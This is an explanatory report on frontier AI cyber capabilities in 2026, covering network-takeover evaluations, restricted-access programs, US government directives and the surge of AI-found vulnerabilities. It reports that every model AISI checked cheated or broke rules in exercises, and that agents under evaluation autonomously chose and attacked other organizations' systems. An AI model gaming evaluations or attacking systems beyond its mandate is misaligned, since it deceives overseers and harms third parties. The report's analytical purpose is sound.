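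GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and a technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI thinks more time or different prompts might have helped. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest run, the one in the headline, took five hours and cost about $50.

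AISI also found that the models treated the network as a research problem. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Earlier models had mostly applied known techniques. AISI had spent five months building and securing Zero Energy and had expected it to last much longer.

| Model | Released in 2026 | The Last Ones | ExploitBench | Zero Energy |
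|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 16 of 32 steps on average, never finished | No full exploits | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected users | Finished 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 in a newer version | 21 of 41 flaws fully exploited | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | Finished 3 of 10 | 2 of 41 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Nearly completed | – | Failed every run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn | – | Perfect score | 11 of 11 completed runs |
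| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Several conditions limit what Zero Energy can show. AISI turned off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't describe the models with those safeguards on. A setup mistake initially gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The range had automated security controls but no security team watching, so nobody knows whether the models could have avoided detection. It was also smaller than most company networks, which made it easier to navigate but left fewer ways in.

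AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Because the models' results were perfect, the test doesn't show how much harder a network they could handle. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI is ahead, because AISI has not yet run other companies' models on this range.

### Where models still fail, and what the tests leave out

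Models did much worse when researchers gave them less help. Lee and colleagues built SEC-bench Pro partly because earlier benchmarks were too easy. Some gave the model a description or crash report that could name the faulty function. Others let it succeed by changing the bytes of one input, much as a fuzzer does, without understanding a large program.

Lee and colleagues collected 344 known flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel, each with millions of lines of code, and tested whether six models could write inputs that triggered them. They report that GPT-5.5, the best of the six, solved 58%. Opus 4.6 often ran out of time but solved most of the tasks it finished in time. The two models succeeded on different browser flaws, so using both would solve more than using either alone. GLM-5, an open-weight model, solved 13 of the 344. All of these models predate the summer of 2026.

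Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) report a more pessimistic result in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*. They tested six general-purpose models from the spring, not including Mythos Preview. In one test, the models classified individual functions as vulnerable or harmless. They wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless functions, and two of them flagged 103 of the 150 samples as vulnerable.

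That is a poor test of an agent, because the models, like the older ones Mozilla tried, couldn't run anything. In the other test, which is harder to dismiss, the models attacked five working web applications with 118 known flaws, without seeing the source code. They found 4–8% of the flaws, and 10–19% when they also had a browser-control tool and a standard web-testing tool.

Dahiya and colleagues argue that general models lack a systematic method, and they report that specialized agents detected more than half the flaws per family. They are also building their own specialized models, which outperformed the general ones in their tests. Some of the gap arose because GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three of every five runs. Still, models were plausibly much weaker on web applications than on browser engines, because web applications contain many logic flaws, and without the source code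 a model can't find the programmer's mistake by reading.

High scores should also be discounted somewhat. AISI checked five leading models for cheating in its exercises and found that all of them took shortcuts or broke the rules. GPT-5.4 did so in about 14% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating may show real hacking skill, but not the skill the exercise was meant to measure. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes another set of tests, in which one model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

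None of AISI's ranges has yet included a person who notices the intrusion and responds. But events outside the ranges suggest that the models' ability extends beyond simulations. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI found and exploited unknown flaws in other organizations' systems over days to weeks, without anyone directing them to. Lbath and colleagues treat this as the first evidence of agents choosing their own targets and completing attacks. They say that Hugging Face, a model-hosting site that was one of the victims, and METR, a research nonprofit, independently confirmed what happened. The agents' success rate is unknown because nobody has a full count of what they tried.

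### Was 2026 a break from the trend?

AISI's best measure of the trend is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI estimates the length of each short task by how long it would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that their results are comparable, but this understates what they can do.

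In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, consistent with the pace that its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives for some other abilities. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. At the revised rate, the time horizon multiplies by about 5.9 in a year, rather than about 2.8. The trend was therefore already speeding up before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

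Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even the faster trend. It's impossible to say how far above, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or longer, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth as well after AISI lifted the token limit. Few people had attempted those six tasks, so the estimates of their length are also rough. AISI said in the spring that it couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

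The evidence for steady progress is strongest for finding flaws. Lbath and colleagues see autonomy as having risen steadily since 2024, one level at a time. Mythos Preview's expert-level accuracy on heavily reviewed code was an important advance, but several other systems had been improving in the same direction. METR's measurements of general software work also suggest a steady trend, with time horizons doubling about every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included.

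All-or-nothing scores can also make steady progress look sudden. Before Mythos Preview, no model had finished The Last Ones, but the best single run had completed 22 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. An attack stopped at step 22 counts as a failure even if the model was close to being able to finish.

This explains less about exploitation. Even though ExploitBench gives partial credit, Mythos Preview scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on AISI's shorter tasks. In the Firefox experiment, the number of working exploits rose from two to 181 between models released two months apart. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score followed within months. 2026 looks like a break in the trend for exploitation, but more like a steep stretch of an already accelerating trend for finding flaws.

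Progress on long attacks is harder to classify. Success on the Zero Energy range rose abruptly, from none of the attempts by a July model to all of the attempts by the autumn models. But AISI can't measure how much harder this range is than The Last Ones, so nobody can place the result on the earlier curve. AISI has raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year and sees no sign of a slowdown. The UK's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published alongside the Zero Energy results.

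For disclosure, the models' improvement at building exploits matters at least as much as their improvement at finding flaws. The 30 days that Project Zero gave users to install a patch depended on working exploits being slow and difficult to build, and the models improved most abruptly at building them.

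## Who may use the strongest models, and who decides?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. This is restricted access, which means offering a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to users the developer or a government has approved. At first Anthropic chose the users itself, but by the end of June the US government was also helping decide who could use the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

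### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its program for approved users Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

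Partners were to use the model for defense, on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their code, test finished programs without using the source code, secure devices such as laptops and servers, and carry out penetration tests, which are attacks that a system's owner authorizes to find out how a real attacker might get in.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if split equally among the first 50 or so organizations. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, one of AISI's 100-million-token attempts at The Last Ones would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. Partners could reach the model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source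 security organizations. Open-source maintainers would have to deal with many of the findings.

Some companies could not join, regardless of what software they maintained. Anthropic's general terms, which it tightened in September 2025, exclude companies that are majority-owned by firms based in places where it doesn't sell its models, such as China.

On June 2 Anthropic extended the program to about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries. Many were in industries with little presence in the first group, including power, water, healthcare and communications. The main criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), is that a successful attack on the organization's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before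 getting access, because anyone who broke into its systems might be able to use the model too.

Anthropic said it had planned the expansion after working for several weeks with existing partners, the security industry, maintainers and the US government. It also said hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, so at best it reached roughly one in a thousand of them. Anthropic wanted to offer models this capable to everyone but acknowledged that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards.

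### Filters for the public, exemptions for professionals

Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on its less capable Opus models first. The main safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks anything that looks like a prohibited task. Defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things, so a strict classifier also blocks legitimate work. Anthropic therefore set up the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which gave vetted security teams versions of its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks.

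The classifiers may interrupt an unvetted user's session without warning. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), a post on a German technology blog, describes a programming session in September in which Claude Opus 5.5 stopped partway through its answer. According to a message, the safeguards had flagged the session as "cyber" and Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, was answering instead. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so something other than the user's own request may trigger them. Van de Meer applied to the CVP the same day, passed an identity check and got access for security research.

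On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing and the CVP into one program with three tiers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), every tier includes Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and future models. The main difference is that the classifiers block less at higher tiers. The public can use Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, with safeguards that "block most cyber work".

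| Access | Who can have it | What they can do | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone Anthropic sells to | Review code, patch known flaws, look for flaws in source code they own, sort security alerts | None |
| Defense | Teams protecting systems they own or maintain; infrastructure operators; smaller security firms; open-source maintainers; researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Also investigate break-ins, analyze malware, and find and confirm flaws | A few days |
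| Red Team | Companies' and governments' own attack-testing teams; security testing firms | Also carry out authorized penetration tests and simulated attacks | Perhaps a few weeks |
| Specialized | A small group of organizations authorized to test high-risk systems | Work with the fewest blocks | Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |

An applicant has to show who they are and why they need the access. An organization can apply for Defense Access simply to protect its own systems, and Anthropic expects many companies to qualify. An individual researcher needs a record of reported flaws to get Defense Access, and cannot currently get Red Team Access. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, explains that Red Team Access users may test only systems they have permission to assess. The classifiers still stop them from, for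 example, deploying ransomware or testing safety systems whose failure could cause physical harm.

Specialized Access is for work on systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems, telephone networks and transfers between banks. Existing Glasswing members moved to this tier without a new review for the models they already used.

Anthropic tested the classifiers by giving Opus 5.5 ten challenges, each requiring a multi-stage cyber operation, and running each one five times. With the public safeguards, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. No attempt under Defense Access failed only because the model lacked the skill, so the limit on what it could do came almost entirely from the classifiers. The challenges were all attacks, though, so the results don't show how often Defense Access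 interrupts ordinary defensive work.

CVP members must also generally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. This is awkward for security teams, whose prompts may describe unfixed flaws in their own products. Anthropic planned to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until then, organizations that already had approval to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without data retention could use the CVP on the same terms.

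OpenAI introduced a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity to have less of their security work blocked, and companies can apply on behalf of whole teams.

A project can also benefit from a strong model without operating it. On October 8, Anthropic (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models on request. The company also launched a program that provides models and on-site engineers to those who defend power grids, water systems and transport networks.

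### The executive order and Gold Eagle

On June 2, the day Glasswing expanded, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order deals with both the flaws that AI models find and the release of the models.

It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" for software flaws with the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and others. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could choose whether to take part. The clearinghouse was supposed to keep searches for flaws from interfering with one another, confirm what they found, help decide which flaws to fix first, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

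*Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the security research project disclose.io, pointed out that the order set no procedure for an AI company to report a flaw to the people who had to fix it. The existing disclosure system would have to handle those reports.

The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. Its members included CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department, along with open-source organizations and infrastructure providers that the White House did not name. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a way to coordinate, which does not require companies to fix anything. The administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Data protection matters because a central list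 of unfixed flaws would be extremely useful to an attacker. A month later, Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that experts thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first.

The order's section on releases directs the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of what a model can do in a cyberattack. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to set up a voluntary arrangement for such models. A developer that took part could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and would work with officials to choose those partners.

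The order also directed CISA to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, more accessible to state and local authorities and to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

The order's section on releases ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license or approval for new models. This doesn't prevent the government from using powers it already had under other laws, and it used them ten days later.

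### What the government blocked and cleared in June

By then Anthropic had two newer models, Fable 5, which it sold to the public with safeguards, and Mythos 5. On June 12, the government issued Anthropic a directive under export control rules, which limit what people and companies may supply to foreigners. The directive suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic then turned off both models for all customers. A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities can't quickly exclude only foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI developers to consider whether they need ways to check nationality.

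The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail, so the main source on it is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should block. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

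Anthropic complied but objected. It had never promised that Fable 5 would resist every jailbreak, and it said no testers had found one that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. It agreed the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

The Commerce Department partly reversed the suspension on June 27. According to a later issue of *Policy Pulse*, the department's letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5, the model with greater cyber abilities, to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", but Fable 5 remained blocked. The public could use neither model until Fable returned. By October 6, Anthropic was listing Fable 5.1, its successor, as generally available.

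*Policy Pulse* describes Mythos 5 as the first model cleared under the executive order's voluntary review. That description is doubtful because the agencies still had five weeks left to design the review, and Anthropic needed clearance only because a compulsory directive had stopped it from offering the model.

OpenAI's case was closer to what the order was meant to achieve. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, only to customers the government had approved. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked it to limit access. The model had scored 96.7% on OpenAI's own cyberattack benchmark, and OpenAI rated its cyber risk as "High", one level below "Critical". OpenAI released it in July, before the August deadline for the classified tests.

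Formally, the government compelled Anthropic and only asked OpenAI, but a request can be hard to refuse in practice. According to an article in the legal publication Lawfare, cited in the same issue of the bulletin, the voluntary system becomes less voluntary when a company depends on government contracts. The export directive, issued two weeks before OpenAI's preview, had also shown what the government could do without a company's agreement.

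In late June, the defenders getting early access did not include independent researchers or the organizations that run disclosure programs. Anthropic's October changes made it possible for some independent researchers to get access through Defense Access if they already had a record of finding flaws.

The tests behind these decisions also became harder for outsiders to check. *Policy Pulse* reported that the government had told CAISI, the US institute that tests AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations after the order, while the UK's AISI continued to publish. CAISI still released results on the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI in July. But the order makes the benchmark for covered models classified, so the public can't see how close a model is to the threshold.

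### Access in December 2026

On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying of the classifiers that "we found they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause had already delayed some launches, and Amodei did not say when it would end.

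Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. One concern there, besides misuse by outsiders, is that a model working inside the company might take actions that nobody authorized.

The same announcement included a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, so the delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet. The separate pause on releases applies to models that Anthropic has already built. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the training delay does not change the availability of Anthropic's current models.

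Anthropic promised all three CVP tiers access to new models, and Amodei's statement mentions only general release. Vetted security teams may therefore get a new model while the public waits, as happened with Mythos Preview in April.

The pause does not bind other developers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with safeguards on public use. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model such as GLM 5.3, because users can download it and run it on their own computers.

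Anthropic itself will decide when its classifiers are good enough to resume general releases. Amodei wants the law to govern some decisions of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Johnson reports that Amodei is also open to rules that block the training or release of a new model until its developer has suitable safeguards, and that he suggested Congress could let a federal center for AI standards decide when a pause is warranted.

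## How many flaws have been found, and how many are real?

On May 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that about 50 Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in roughly a month. In November, the number of CVE records published during the year passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. Neither figure is a count of independently confirmed flaws found by AI, because outsiders can't check the first and the second includes flaws that people found without AI.

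### What the big totals count

The partners searched mainly their own software, and most found hundreds of serious flaws each. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Anthropic didn't explain how the other partners had confirmed their findings or rated their severity. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German technology site, points out that partners can also fix flaws in their own products quietly, so outsiders can measure only Anthropic's separate search of open-source code.

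Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, counting all sources. It credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of those as high severity.

Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws on July 14, its monthly "Patch Tuesday", according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). That total covers all of Microsoft's products and includes flaws regardless of how they were found. In *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, Wilson (2026) objects to using such totals to measure risk, because some bugs are much easier to exploit than others.

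The CVE total is broader still and varies by tracker. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, had counted 100,222 records for 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck had given a total of 93,450 four days earlier. Four days of new records can't explain that gap, so its two figures probably use different counting rules or cut-off dates. By any of these counts, the 2026 total was already roughly double the 2025 total with six weeks of the year left.

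### From 37,966 candidates to 230 CVE records

In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) complain that people use "bug" for several different things and then compare the counts. They call a model's report of a possible flaw a candidate report. It becomes an accepted vulnerability once the maintainer or the responsible security team confirms that it is a real security problem. An exploitable vulnerability must also give an attacker a credible way to use it, under stated assumptions about the attacker's abilities.

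These figures from Anthropic's dashboard show how much the counts can differ within one search. They cover open-source software and all Claude models as of November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Findings | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any human check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms have examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real |
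| Reported | 5,087 | Findings that Anthropic or the firms sent to the maintainers of 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reported findings that maintainers have responded to |
| CVE record | 230 | CVE numbers issued for findings in the program |

The steepest drop, from candidates to reviewed findings, occurs mainly because the firms had examined only 17% of the candidates. They rejected 367 of those, so false alarms explain little of the drop. Nobody knows how many of the 31,590 unexamined candidates are real.

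Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings directly to maintainers without the outside check, so the reported findings are not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed ones. Anthropic warns that these 3,225 may contain false positives. The other 1,862 had gone through the firms first. The dashboard's opening line uses "vulnerabilities" for all 5,087, although most reached maintainers without independent confirmation. In May, the dashboard showed 1,596 reported findings in 281 projects, so the number of reports roughly tripled in under six months.

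CVE records understate the number of real flaws because maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some release a fix without one. Others use a GitHub Security Advisory, a similar public notice on the code-hosting site. Anthropic's findings had received 503 of these GitHub advisories, and some findings have both an advisory and a CVE record. A single finding can also have two CVE numbers, as one memory flaw in wolfSSL does.

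The dashboard doesn't count exploitable flaws, because someone would have to work out a plausible attack for each finding. Known attacks give only a minimum. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 CVE records, more than the dashboard's 230 because it also searches advisories and Linux kernel changes. It knows of attacks that use two of those flaws. Some of the other 440 may also be exploitable, and the count leaves out any attacks that nobody has noticed.

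### What a 94% confirmation rate means

The firms' 94.2% confirmation rate may not hold for the remaining candidates, because the firms didn't review a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes findings of high and critical severity. The rate also mostly measures whether a bug exists, since even bugs that maintainers won't fix count toward it.

Reviewers agreed with Mythos Preview less often about how severe a flaw was than about whether it was real. By May, outside firms, or occasionally Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. Anthropic then had 6,202 findings that the model had rated this severe, and it used the 62.4% rate to estimate that nearly 3,900 of them would be high or critical.

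Maintainers seem to be stricter about which flaws they call severe. KIberblick mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know better than an outside firm how people use their software, though they may also prefer not to announce a critical flaw in it.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions the 94.2% on different grounds. By November, Anthropic had marked about 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419 others. Anthropic marks a finding "duplicate" when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If an outsider had already reported the bug, Anthropic handles it separately, in some cases as a withdrawal. VulnCheck misread the duplicates as evidence that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws while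 Anthropic's reports waited.

Claude often reported the same bug several times, and Anthropic counted some of those repeats in its published total of reported findings. The total fell when Anthropic removed them in November.

### What happened at curl

curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about the project's security reports in unusual detail. In September 2025 the seven-person security team was getting three or four reports a week, and only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*.

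Many of the reports in that period were AI-written nonsense. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examines one that described a crash that never happened in a function that didn't exist, and included a fabricated debugger session and memory contents. curl's team still had to read such reports closely enough to reject them. Because curl paid bounties, a person could use AI to write a plausible report in minutes and hope for a payment. The project ended its bounty program on February 1, 2026.

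Then the reports got better. When someone asked what curl had done to improve them in March, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), answered "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the bounty may have discouraged some people from sending junk, but it can't explain why more good reports arrived than before, even though curl no longer paid for them. By late May the team was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. In a post quoted by Willison (2026) in *The pressure*, Stenberg said he thought the quality was higher than ever. In one week of October the team got about ten reports a day.

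In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says that worthless reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and that AI played some part in all the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months. The reports are usually accurate about the code, though far too long. They are much less reliable about whether a bug is a vulnerability, which human reporters also get wrong.

curl's experience with Anthropic's models shows the same weakness. The first scan with Mythos Preview produced five "confirmed" flaws. After several hours of work, the team had one vulnerability of low severity, one ordinary bug, and three complaints about behavior that the documentation already described (Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*).

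On November 5, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent the curl project 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

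By that count, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The 91% rate is close to the 94.2% from the outside firms. The scanner's success rate therefore depends on whether all real problems are counted or only vulnerabilities.

curl is a hard test, because experts and automated tools have examined its code for years. The project had also recently raised its standard for calling something a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have qualified a year earlier. Even so, the share of plain bugs was nearly double the 43% or so that curl had seen in other reports during 2026.

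Some of the flaws people now report to curl are serious. The project released its October version early because of one high-severity flaw, and also fixed 21 less severe vulnerabilities. Stenberg says maintainers shouldn't ignore AI-written reports, because that would leave users exposed to the real flaws among them. But he thinks curl may reconsider taking part if the scanner keeps sending such minor findings.

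### Did AI cause the rise?

KIberblick reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". If he is right, most of that searching is done by people outside Anthropic, which is credited on 442 CVE records, about 0.5% of the year's total. His estimate is hard to verify because CVE records usually don't show whether the finder used AI.

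The yearly CVE total was growing before Mythos Preview existed, from about 40,000 in 2024 to 48,185 in 2025, according to Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026). YesWeHack's *CVE surge* describes new European disclosure laws and more spending on security testing, but reports that Jerry Gamblin, a researcher who tracks CVE totals, doesn't think such trends explain the earlier record rise. There is simply more software to find flaws in. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, accounted for 495 CVE records in the first half of 2026, more than Oracle or Apple.

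Some of the growth comes from how organizations assign CVE numbers. The CVE Program has allowed more organizations to issue them, which is partly why published records rose, according to Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks attacks on known flaws. Projects also differ in which flaws they number. The Linux kernel team gives a number to almost any bug fix that might matter for security, a rule quoted in the forum thread *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*. Linux led all vendors with 2,308 records in the first half of the year. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer who posts as gregkh, complained that other vendors submit only the flaws they feel like submitting. If those vendors submitted more of the flaws they know about, the total would rise even if nobody found more.

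Looking at organizations that were already issuing CVE numbers can help separate these causes. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organizations in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Mythos Preview. Newcomers to the CVE system can't account for much of that increase, though established vendors might have begun publishing flaws they used to fix without disclosing.

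curl and Firefox are better evidence. curl became stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, yet its reports multiplied and all the recent ones involved AI. At Mozilla, a single model found more flaws for one release than the company credited to every other source that month. AI is very probably the main cause of the 2026 surge at heavily used projects like these. Its share of the 100,000 is much less certain, because that total includes thousands of small products whose vendors have published nothing comparable.

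AI also explains the speed of the increase better than new laws or numbering rules, which would probably have raised the number of CVE records more gradually. In June, FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecast 66,000 records for 2026. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* shows that this forecast already allowed for AI. By mid-November the total was almost 50% above the forecast.

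The additional flaws seem less serious on average. Trend Micro reports that the share of CVE records rated critical roughly halved as the total grew.

### Has the flood peaked?

On November 9, The Register reported that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into the kernel, saw signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked. Each old flaw needs fixing only once, so a surge that comes from searching old code should eventually subside. The decline should appear in the kernel earlier than in most software because so many people have been searching it.

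Stenberg (2026) took the opposite view three weeks earlier in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. He saw no end to curl's "avalanche" and expected no decrease for several months, although he has also said it will probably slow eventually. Hendrix and Faler report that Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, warned in mid-November that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away.

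CVE totals don't show a peak yet. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 records in the first eight months of the year, or about 240 a day. If CVE.ICU's total for mid-November is comparable, the pace from September to mid-November was about 540 a day. Torvalds could still be right, because a CVE record often appears weeks or months after somebody finds the flaw, and the kernel team assigns CVE numbers after the fix. The number of patches could already be falling while the number of CVE records published each day is still rising.

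A decline in patches wouldn't necessarily mean that the models were running out of flaws to find. Help Net Security notes that published counts often dip just because the people doing the work were on vacation or ill. In early November, Anthropic had as many as 4,100 confirmed findings that it had not yet reported, and it says that human review limits its reporting. Stronger models may also find flaws in code that earlier models have already searched. The number of new reports reaching maintainers is probably a better early sign that flaws are running out than patches or CVE records, and at curl that number was still rising in late October.

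## Why do fixes lag behind discoveries?

After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it, write a fix, test and release it, and get it into every product that contains the faulty code. Each user then has to install the fix to be protected. AI speeds up parts of this work, but people still do or approve most of it, and they now have far more flaws to deal with. In May 2026 Anthropic described the bottleneck as "the human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches".

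### From the report to the user

In the image library example, the two volunteer maintainers start with triage. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a plausible report can force them to read unfamiliar code, work out whether an attacker controls the input, check which versions have the flaw and try the proof of concept.

AI helps most with spotting duplicate reports. Even simple AI tools can match a new report to an existing one, according to *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits' account of searching 19 open-source projects for flaws with OpenAI's models. False alarms and exaggerated severity are harder to filter out, because models rate everything as critical without guidance. The best improvements came from written rules on what a project counts as a vulnerability, which someone who knows the project has to write.

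The next stage is writing the fix. Many Glasswing partners have Mythos Preview write patches, according to Anthropic, but the maintainers still have to decide whether a patch is right. A patch that rejected every image above a certain width would stop the attack, but it might also stop an astronomer from opening a legitimate image of the sky. Pesoli and colleagues add that people can review one such change by hand, but after a hundred they struggle to understand what their software does. In April, Dahlman (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that models produce code that is both correct and secure about half the time, even on simple tests, though newer models may do better.

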